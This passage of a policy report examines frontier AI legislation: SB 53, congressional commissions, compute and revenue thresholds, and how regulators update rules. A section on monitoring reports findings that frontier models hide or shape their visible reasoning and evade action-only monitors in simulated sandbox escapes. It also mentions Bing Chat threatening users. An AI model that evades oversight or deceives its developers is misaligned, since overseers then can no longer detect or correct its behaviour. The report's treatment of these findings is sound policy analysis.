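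| Require incident reports from developers and invite them from users | Both included |
| Define incidents narrowly at first, then revise | Narrow definition, which only the legislature can change |
| Don't rely on training compute alone, and provide a way to update thresholds | Compute threshold, with heavier duties for companies above a revenue line, and yearly advice to the legislature on updates |

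The working group had named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments. The act's findings repeat that sentence but leave out the evaluations. An earlier version of SB 53 had required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these changes to opponents' concerns, so they reflect the politics of the bill and are very weak evidence about the quality of the group's advice.

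The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) calls the law "responsive to the recommendations". That is true, but the recommendations were so general that the same description would have fit a much stronger or weaker bill. The group's three leaders wrote, more cautiously, that the law "moves us towards" their principles. A legislature that wants a clearer verdict could ask its commission to rank its recommendations and to comment on the bill once it is drafted.

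Despite the long preparation, the final steps were rushed. The committee heard SB 53 on September 11, six days after the bill was last amended, and the committee's analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly voted the next day.

### What Congress enacted from its two commissions

Congress created both commissions through the defense authorization act for 2019. People often cite them as successes because much of their advice became law, but counts of how much vary depending on who did them.

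The AI commission unanimously approved its final report and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Its former spokesperson told The Batch that the 2021 defense act included 19 of its recommendations. That act became law on January 1, two months before the final report, so the 19 must have come from the commission's interim work. The commission then planned to spend six months promoting its final proposals for the next defense act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Lamberth (2021), at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that the next act included several of them. That second act also required the Pentagon to brief Congress every year on its progress with the recommendations, according to AGORA's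 *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

The Batch also reports that Congress wrote the commission's recommendations into "over 190 laws" in 2021. This can't be a count of statutes, because the defense act signed on December 27 that year was only the 81st public law of that Congress. The figure may count separate provisions or bills that never passed.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's influence on legislation is easier to check, because a list published by WisPolitics matches sections of the 2021 defense act to the commission's numbered recommendations. Section 1752, for example, created the National Cyber Director that the commission had proposed in recommendation 1.3. The commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020, and its co-chairs counted 26 commission recommendations in the act (Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020)). That is about a third,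 if all 26 came from the original report.

*2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) rates 29 of the 82 recommendations (35%) as implemented, down from 39 (48%) a year earlier. "Implemented" can mean a law, an executive order or "other definitive action", so the 29 are not all statutes. *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) gave a headline figure of about 80%, which also counts recommendations that were nearing implementation. The 2025 edition describes more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including later ones, as implemented or nearing implementation, but its own chart shows 79, or 68%.

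The decline shows how easily an administration can undo changes that rest on executive action. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a center that the previous administration had re-established to share intelligence on cyber threats. The office of the National Cyber Director, which is established by statute, remains. But a statute does not protect an agency's staff or budget. The federal cyber defense agency is also established by statute, and it has lost people and contracts.

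These commissions had two advantages that a commission on frontier AI might lack. Congress passes a defense act every year and could add their proposals to it. And many of their recommendations set requirements for government agencies, which provokes less opposition than setting them for companies. Even so, Congress has not adopted the Solarium commission's proposal to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, which would cost little and regulate nobody.

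### Baird's case for a commission on AI

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission that would make its first report in six months. Zoë Baird advised the US commerce secretary under President Biden and is now at the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The members would include the heads of relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and of companies, including AI developers. They would answer four questions:

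1. What should the federal government do about AI risk, and which capabilities does it need to build?
2. What do developers and the companies that use AI owe the public, and how should the government enforce this?
3. How should developers, agencies and allies share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird's main argument is that AI developers are asking for regulation of their own products, which companies rarely do, so the debate should now be about how government should act, not whether it should. The companies' warnings are good evidence that they see real danger, but weaker evidence about which rules to pass, because a large developer may favor rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

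The proposal also rests on precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a task force on national security and information. In six months it produced a plan for intelligence agencies to share what they knew. Agencies began to carry out the plan while the official 9/11 Commission was still working, and the commission absorbed its ideas over the next 20 months. Baird is not a neutral judge of Markle's work, but the example suggests that a university or foundation could start on the four questions before Congress agrees to anything.

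Six months would be very fast. The Solarium commission took about 19 months to report after the law that created it, and the AI commission took about two and a half years. California's group took under nine months, but it did not need a statute or a bipartisan list of appointees, and it did not try to settle relations with China. Baird wants the new Congress to be ready to act by spring. A six-month commission created on October 23, the day the article appeared, would have reported in late April 2027. One that Congress creates in the new year would probably report in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. A mandate limited to the first two questions would make the deadline more realistic.

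Baird wants Congress to act before the report is finished. The article calls for government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Lawmakers deciding whether to wait can act early on little evidence or risk acting too late, which is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. The international AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio, which the California group used heavily, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

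In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue for building evidence first. They want scientific understanding to inform policy, and they also write that "policy should accelerate evidence generation" (quoted in Beckwith, 2025, *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*). They treat expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to find out more. This approach appeals to legislatures because a duty based on a guess can be both expensive and wrong, and companies that have paid to comply will then resist changing it.

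The 2024 article, an earlier statement of this position by some of the same people, said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. The reply by Casper and colleagues starts from how companies and researchers produce evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without explaining publicly what had gone wrong. Researchers study easily measured harms more than hard-to-measure ones, and many have ties to companies that regulation would affect. A legislature that waits for evidence from this system may wait longest for the evidence companies would rather not produce.

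The problem is worse when disasters are rare. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings. On this view, a good record so far is weak evidence about a danger that comes with a new level of capability.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. They set quotations from the tobacco and climate debates beside one from the debate over SB 1047, and the quotations are hard to tell apart. The comparison shows that people can abuse the argument for more research, but not that the argument is wrong about AI. In both historical cases, the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would include cases where governments feared a new technology, held off regulating it, and were right to.

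The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by making them test and keep records. Missing evidence may be a reason to hesitate over substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. The *Science* article also calls for policy that generates evidence. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a legislature needs before it blocks a model or makes developers pay for harm.

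### The calls to slow down

Events in 2026 made it harder to defend waiting for a commission to report. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The fear is that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. A six-month study could then be out of date before lawmakers voted on it.

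Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could comply with such rules more easily than a small company could, but that alone does not make them bad. A commission with independent members could examine each rule on its merits.

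In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani (also a lead writer of the California report) and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. If they are right, hospitals and employers will take years to reorganize around AI, and a legislature has time to study its rules on hiring tools or medical advice. The argument is weaker for a model that could help one person make a weapon, because that person doesn't need an organization to change. Kapoor and colleagues do take the automation of AI research seriously, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense. Work on resilience, such as better detection of disease outbreaks, can start without a commission on frontier models.

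### What can go first

A measure is a good candidate for passing early if it will produce useful information whatever the commission concludes and lawmakers can easily repeal it later. Requirements to publish safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers fit this description. So does a safe harbor for independent researchers, which would stop companies from banning or suing people who test their models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one in March 2024. It would cost the state very little, though a legislature would have to define good faith carefully so that attackers could not claim its protection.

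Disclosure imposes little burden, mainly because the leading developers already produce most of the information. For the same reason, it may change little at those companies. SB 53 sets no standard for what a safety framework must achieve, so a company can comply by writing a weak one and following it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the full duties. A duty to publish test results can also discourage testing, since a company that doesn't test for a danger has no results to publish. Because disclosure rules compel speech, US courts may strike down any that require more than plain facts.

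Incident reporting has its own problems. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits are probably larger. People who are legally required to report incidents often don't, as studies of adverse drug reactions have found. If the definition of an incident is too broad, serious cases can be overlooked among trivial ones. SB 53 avoids that, but three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm, so the state won't learn of many near misses, which are often the best warning. California has corrected this kind of mistake before, amending its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

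Passing a disclosure law may also weaken the political pressure for further legislation, because legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI and voters may agree. SB 53's findings state that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed", but the act does not require the legislature to return to the subject. A bill that creates early reporting duties could also set a deadline for a committee to hold hearings on the reports.

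The reviewers Baird wants inside companies are a harder case. They would produce evidence that no published report contains, but they would need security clearance, technical skill and protection from the company's influence, and few such people are available. Power to block training or release is the least suitable measure to pass early, because officials would need a test for when a risk is too high, and working out that test should be one of a commission's main tasks. If lawmakers think the danger is too close to wait, they can still grant the power for a short period and have the commission propose the test before the power expires.

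SB 1047 combined disclosure, audits, a new state board and limits on release, so a single veto stopped all of them. A legislature that expects opposition to the stronger measures can put the disclosure requirements in a separate bill.

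## Writing definitions and thresholds that stay correct

Even a short disclosure bill must define who has to disclose. Legislators usually do this with a number, such as an amount of training compute, that separates frontier models from the rest on the day they vote. Choosing such a number is fairly easy, but choosing one that still works two years later is much harder.

### Five ways to define what a law covers

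The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can apply it early. They have to reserve chips long before a large training run, so they know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The EU's AI Act relies on this. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it.

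But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. A threshold covers too many models once ordinary ones use as much compute as frontier models did a few years earlier. It misses dangerous models when developers get the same abilities from less compute. It also misses small specialized models that are dangerous in one field, which was one of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047. A developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶.

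A revenue threshold exempts start-ups and universities. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what the developer's models can do. A company funded by investors could train one of the world's strongest models before it sold anything. If the law looks at the previous calendar year, a company whose revenue passes the threshold in February is also not covered until the following January. A law that counts affiliates' revenue can instead cover too many companies, because a small AI laboratory owned by an oil company would qualify as large.

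A threshold based on training spending is tied more closely to the model itself. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety practices of frontier developers, applied to companies that had spent over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million on such models in total (New York State Senate). However, a spending threshold becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold, because it is affected by cheaper chips as well as better training methods. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls threefold a year, the cost of that ability falls about 4.5-fold a year, so training that cost $100 million would cost about $5 million two years later.

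Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about, but developers can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A team that gives a model ten minutes and no tools may miss a serious danger that another team finds by giving it a week and a web browser. A test can also cover too many models if it measures a harmless skill that strong models happen to share.

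Single tests also become obsolete, as FrontierMath's hardest tier did in 14 months. An index that combines many benchmarks should last longer. On Epoch's index, the best model's score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. But if a law relied on such an index, a private research group could change who the law covers by adjusting a formula.

Under designation, an official names particular models or companies. This can catch a model that falls below every numerical threshold. But the official needs evidence, which may arrive only after release, and companies cannot predict the decision as they can with a threshold. An understaffed regulator will probably designate too few models, and a regulator could designate a company because of a grudge.

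### The numbers in four laws

The AI Act combines three of these methods. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The act presumes a model has those capabilities when its cumulative training compute is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations.

A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria include the number of users, scalability and access to tools (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

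California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. In all three laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every developer above the compute threshold has basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and large ones must also publish a safety framework.

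The texts are California's SB 53; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York defined large developers by compute until the 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue threshold.

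| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Who can change the numbers | Required review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None | European Commission, by delegated act | "When necessary", with no set interval |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Legislature | Department of Technology recommends any updates by January 1, 2027, then yearly |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Legislature | An office in the Department of Financial Services reports yearly from January 1, 2028, with any recommended updates |
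| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Legislature | The state's emergency management agency reports yearly by January 1, starting in 2029, with any recommended updates |

New York's office can also make rules to implement the act and can add reporting duties, but a rule probably could not replace a number set in the statute.

California's review is the most specific. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favor compute and revenue over measured capability, so the review is more likely to change the threshold's value than to introduce a new kind of test. The department must also follow any federal definition to the extent that it fits the purposes of SB 53.

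Identical thresholds let companies work out once whether they are covered in all three states. But if 10²⁶ turns out to be the wrong threshold, three legislatures have to correct it.

The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, but it has been slow to use this power. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The digital omnibus amended much of the act that summer, but the text of July 27 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

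Article 51 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", which lets the Commission decide when an update is needed. A drafter could instead require the Commission to publish a decision every year, even if it decides to keep the threshold unchanged.

Drafters should also write these numbers out in words. "One hundred septillion" is awkward, but it is harder to garble than an exponent. The plain-text copy of New York's bill prints its threshold of 10²⁶ operations as "10º26". A copy that lost the superscript would set the threshold at 1,026 operations, which a phone performs in a tiny fraction of a second.

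### How fast a compute line becomes outdated

A fixed compute threshold tends to become outdated because the largest training runs keep growing and developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 1 / log₁₀(g) years to grow tenfold. Epoch AI reports fivefold annual growth since 2020 for frontier language models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports about the same for the most compute-intensive models. At that rate, the largest runs would go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 1.4 years, compared with about 1.7 years at fourfold growth. They would grow 25-fold between the start of 2027 and Illinois's first report two years later.

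The second trend works in the opposite direction. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that needs C operations today will need C / rᵗ after t years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put r at roughly 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60. The table applies these rates to an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

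| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Such an ability is already right at the American threshold, so the next improvement in training takes it below that threshold. The EU's threshold would cover it for between seven months and a little over three years.

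The range is so wide partly because the rate is hard to measure. Researchers look for a newer model that matches an older one with less compute, but few pairs of models match closely, and small differences in timing distort the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless comparison could take a fivefold saving in one month, assume that it repeats every month, and produce a rate of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year.

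A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the savings depend strongly on how much compute a developer uses. Most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from developers switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and finding a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes help more at larger scales. If later improvements are similar, a developer with a small cluster gains less than the headline rate suggests, and dangerous abilities will fall below a compute threshold more slowly than the table shows.

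Drafters should still do the calculation despite this uncertainty. A committee can test its proposed threshold at yearly rates of two, three and six to see what the law would cover on the date of its first scheduled review. If the threshold fails at all three rates, the review is scheduled too late.

### How many models each line covers

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In May 2025, Epoch forecast around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. It forecast 235 by 2030, with scenarios of 61 and 528.

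More models exceed the EU's lower threshold. In an earlier count, probably from 2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates some of it from benchmark scores, but a regulator would need the developers' own records. Epoch's forecast leaves out models that aren't publicly known, and it counts new training runs rather than products. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further. SB 53 requires a new report for each "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, so California could receive many more reports than the forecast implies.

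Epoch concludes that a regulator will have to either cope with many models or raise its threshold. A small office could closely read ten reports a year. With 235, it would have to choose which ones to check, and it could overlook the new model that deserves attention among many ordinary ones.

### Whether to raise the line or lower it

The forecasts are a reason to raise the threshold, and the review duties mostly are too. Under Article 51, thresholds should "reflect the state of the art". Under SB 53, the Department of Technology is to keep the definition of a frontier model matched to models "at the frontier". A reviewer who tracks the leading developers will therefore almost always propose a higher threshold.

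*The Closing Window* argues instead that the threshold has to come down if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. Eventually a single consumer graphics chip might be enough, and then no compute threshold would work. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for a change, so the Commission could raise or lower its threshold.

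The disagreement comes from two different purposes. A legislature that wants early warning of new abilities should raise its threshold as the frontier advances. If it wants to control a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen, it should lower the threshold as smaller models gain that ability, because a model that can help make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a stronger one comes out.

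Weaker models catch up quickly. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in its tests of hacking ability, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. If a law's threshold rises as the best models improve, a model like this could fall outside the law just as it becomes available to everyone. Some dangers do shrink in that time, for instance if software companies have used the stronger models to find and fix their own flaws, but human biology can't be patched the way software can.

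A single threshold can't serve both purposes, so a bill could set a lower one with light duties, such as registration and incident reports, and a higher one with mandatory testing. Reviewers could raise the higher threshold as models grow and keep or reduce the lower one. The three state laws have two tiers, but they separate them by revenue, so a company with low revenue has the lighter duties however strong its model is. Any bill should state which danger each threshold is meant to track, so that reviewers don't have to guess whether to raise or lower it.

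### Compute spent after pretraining and in use

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, used to take nearly all of a model's training compute. Developers now use more compute than before for later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. All three state laws include compute used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in the total, and the EU counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. Other legislatures should also count the later stages, because a threshold that covered only the first training run would be easy to avoid.

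The state definitions still leave a gap when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a second company uses a thousandth of that compute to remove its safeguards. The modified version seems to count as a frontier model, since the total includes the original training. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold. The second company has not, so it would probably have no duties. Illinois words its definition differently, and a court could read it as either including or excluding the second company.

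Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, creates a similar problem. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability, and its own training may need only a fraction of the compute. The early version of New York's bill defined "knowledge distillation", but the amended act does not mention it. In the EU, a smaller variant of a large model still counts as a general-purpose model if the large one did, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The basic duties therefore apply to the variant, but the stricter ones for systemic risk do not apply automatically.

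None of the four compute thresholds includes the compute a model uses once it is running, even though models can do better work when they have longer to reason or when many copies check one another's answers. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the American threshold, and run thousands of copies on one problem for a month. Developers are increasingly able to do this. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

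The threshold should not include the compute used to run a model, because a popular homework chatbot uses far more of it than a dangerous model that one laboratory runs in private. It makes more sense for a law to require developers to test a model with at least as much time, and as many copies and tools, as a well-funded user could give it. The EU can also cover a dangerous model below the threshold through the other parts of Article 51, because neither the capability test nor designation depends on training compute.

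### Duties that name a technique and duties that name a result

The wording of a law's requirements can become outdated, just as its definition of who is covered can. A law can require a technique, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, or a result, such as detecting a model's attempts to evade its developer's control.

The first kind of duty is already losing its value. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

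A law that named a different technique, replacing "reasoning" with "actions", would have a similar problem. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run untrusted software, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

A duty to achieve a result remains relevant whichever technique works best, but it is harder to enforce. If a developer reports that it found no attempts at evasion, its model may be well behaved or its monitoring may be poor. To distinguish the two, a legislature could require the developer to plant known examples of misbehavior among its records, without telling the people or systems doing the monitoring, and publish the share they caught. If visible reasoning became useless for monitoring, the published share would fall.

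SB 53 sensibly asks large developers how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and names no technique. All three states also require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The weakness of these laws is that developers can report only the deception they notice. If their monitoring gets worse, they will report fewer incidents, and a state's yearly summary could make the drop look like an improvement.

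There is still a case for naming a technique now. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, and a developer racing a competitor may be tempted to give it up for a faster model. A temporary requirement to preserve it belongs in a regulator's rule or guidance, which is easier to withdraw than a statute.

### The case for exact rules and for broad standards

An exact rule, such as a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, settles in advance what the law requires, while a broad standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves that for a regulator or court to decide in each case.

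Companies can plan around an exact rule, and a small agency can check compliance without hiring many experts. An exact rule also leaves officials little room to favor one company over another. The Italian research on unclear laws suggests that such certainty has economic value. Mistakes in exact rules are also easy to see, which helps when a technology changes quickly. Anyone with a list of models can show that a compute threshold has become outdated, which is much harder to do for a vague term like "advanced".

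Broad standards can adapt without a new vote. A duty to take "appropriate" precautions can require more in 2028 than in 2026, and a developer can't avoid it by staying just under a numerical threshold. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up. That is a good reason to keep the duties general, but a law still needs a number, since even the transparency laws Bailey discusses set exact thresholds for who must publish.

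Standards reduce accountability because the people who give them meaning are mostly unelected. They also cost more to apply. Colorado's duty of reasonable care would have applied to every employer with a covered hiring tool, and each would have needed advice on what the duty meant. Standards are more practical for frontier models than for hiring tools because frontier developers are few and have large legal departments, and a regulator could talk to each of them. This advantage will shrink if the number of covered developers grows along with the number of covered models.

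Laws on frontier models probably work best with an exact threshold for coverage and broader wording for duties. Developers need to know whether a law covers them before they spend heavily on a training run, but the right precautions depend on what the finished model can do.

A threshold can safely be more rigid when the duties it triggers are lighter. The EU lets providers contest the presumption that applies above its threshold and lets the Commission designate models below it. The three states have no such exceptions, which is tolerable while their laws mainly require reports and, in Illinois, audits, because a developer covered by mistake loses some staff time. If a state added the power to block a release, a mistake could keep a harmless product off the market or leave a dangerous one outside the law, so the bill would need exceptions like the EU's.

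A broad duty can also include a safe harbor, which is an exact list of steps that are enough to comply. Developers that want certainty can follow the list, while others can show that they meet the duty in another way. When a listed step stops working, the regulator can remove it without changing the duty. But the list has to exist on the day the duty begins, and the standards for the EU's high-risk rules were not ready in time.

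## Delegating the technical detail to a regulator

A regulator can change a threshold or drop an outdated test while the legislature is out of session, but only if a statute clearly gives it that power. To do this well, it also needs staff who understand the models.

### How a US agency makes a rule

Suppose a statute sets a compute threshold and lets a federal agency change it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and later laws and presidential orders, the agency would normally take these steps:

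1. Staff study the problem and draft a proposal. No general time limit applies.
2. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft, normally within 90 days.
3. The agency publishes the proposal and takes public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. Staff revise the rule and write answers to the significant comments.
5. The White House office reviews the final version, again normally within 90 days.
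6. The agency publishes the rule. It takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later if it is a major rule.

Two full reviews, 60 days of comments and a 60-day wait add up to 300 days, not counting the time to write the rule. Reviews often finish early, but the writing can take years. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 16 rules from several agencies took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 GAO reported that the federal workplace safety agency had averaged more than seven years on the 58 significant standards it issued between 1981 and 2010.

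Officials and experts told GAO that procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict review by courts had all slowed the workplace standards. Legal scholars call this "ossification" and disagree about how common it is. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied federal rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements generally did not stop agencies from issuing rules fairly quickly. Responding to a later study of theirs, law professor Richard Pierce argued that most of the rules it covered were minor and that ossification affects the few that matter most.

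Both can be right. A rule that changes one number needs less analysis than a standard for a toxic dust, so GAO's averages probably overstate how long the rule would take. But if that number determines whether a company must delay a product worth billions of dollars, the company will hire economists and lawyers to contest it, and the agency will have to answer all their objections.

### Rules that take effect before the comments

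An interim final rule is a binding rule that an agency publishes before taking comments and may revise afterwards. The 1946 act allows this when the agency has "good cause", meaning the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Congress can also authorize interim final rules directly or exempt a whole field from the usual procedure.

Agencies often issue rules without publishing a proposal first. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that they did this for about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010. They often asked for comments afterwards but did not always answer them. A court can throw out a rule issued this way if it finds the agency's claim of an emergency unconvincing.

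Export controls on AI chips avoid most of that risk, since Congress exempted export-control rules from the notice-and-comment requirement and from the usual form of court review. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set levels of both computing performance and communication speed with other chips. Nvidia soon designed a version for China that communicated slowly enough to fall outside the rule. The department closed this gap with another interim final rule, which took effect 13 months after the first. It did not have to wait for public comments, but officials still had to understand the new chip, agree on a better measure and settle the text with other departments.

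An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closed another gap, which had let Chinese AI companies use restricted Nvidia chips by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all remote access to restricted chips.

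The department could bind companies immediately, but only about four years after the first chip controls. Part of the difficulty was that export-control law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and it was unclear whether renting time on a chip abroad counts. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law explicitly to remote access. If the law had explicitly delegated authority over "access to computing power" from the start, officials would have avoided this problem.

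The AI Diffusion Rule shows how easily an administration can remove a rule made this way. The Biden administration announced it on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. It would have let close allies buy advanced chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and controlled exports of the most capable closed models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it and would not enforce it in the meantime. Companies that had prepared for the rule had wasted their work.

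An ordinary rule is harder to reverse. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement that cars have automatic seat belts or airbags, and two years later the Supreme Court held that it had not given adequate reasons for doing so. The agency had to reconsider, and new cars eventually got the equipment. Notice and comment takes longer partly because agencies build a record of evidence, which a later administration has to address before it can undo the rule.

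### The EU's delegated acts

In the EU, a law can let the European Commission change the law's non-essential parts by delegated act. The Commission consults experts from the national governments and usually publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council can object. Under the AI Act they have three months, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the delegated act takes effect. Parliament and the Council cannot amend it, so if either dislikes one paragraph, it has to accept or reject the whole text.

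A delegated act on researchers' access to data from large online platforms took 30 months from the first request for evidence to taking effect. The Commission asked for evidence in April 2023, published a draft on October 29, 2024, and adopted the act on July 2, 2025. The act took effect on October 29, 2025. It set up a whole system for vetting researchers, so changing the AI Act's compute threshold should take less work. But even a short draft has to go through the comment and objection periods, which together take about four months.

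### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, under a case called *Chevron*, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

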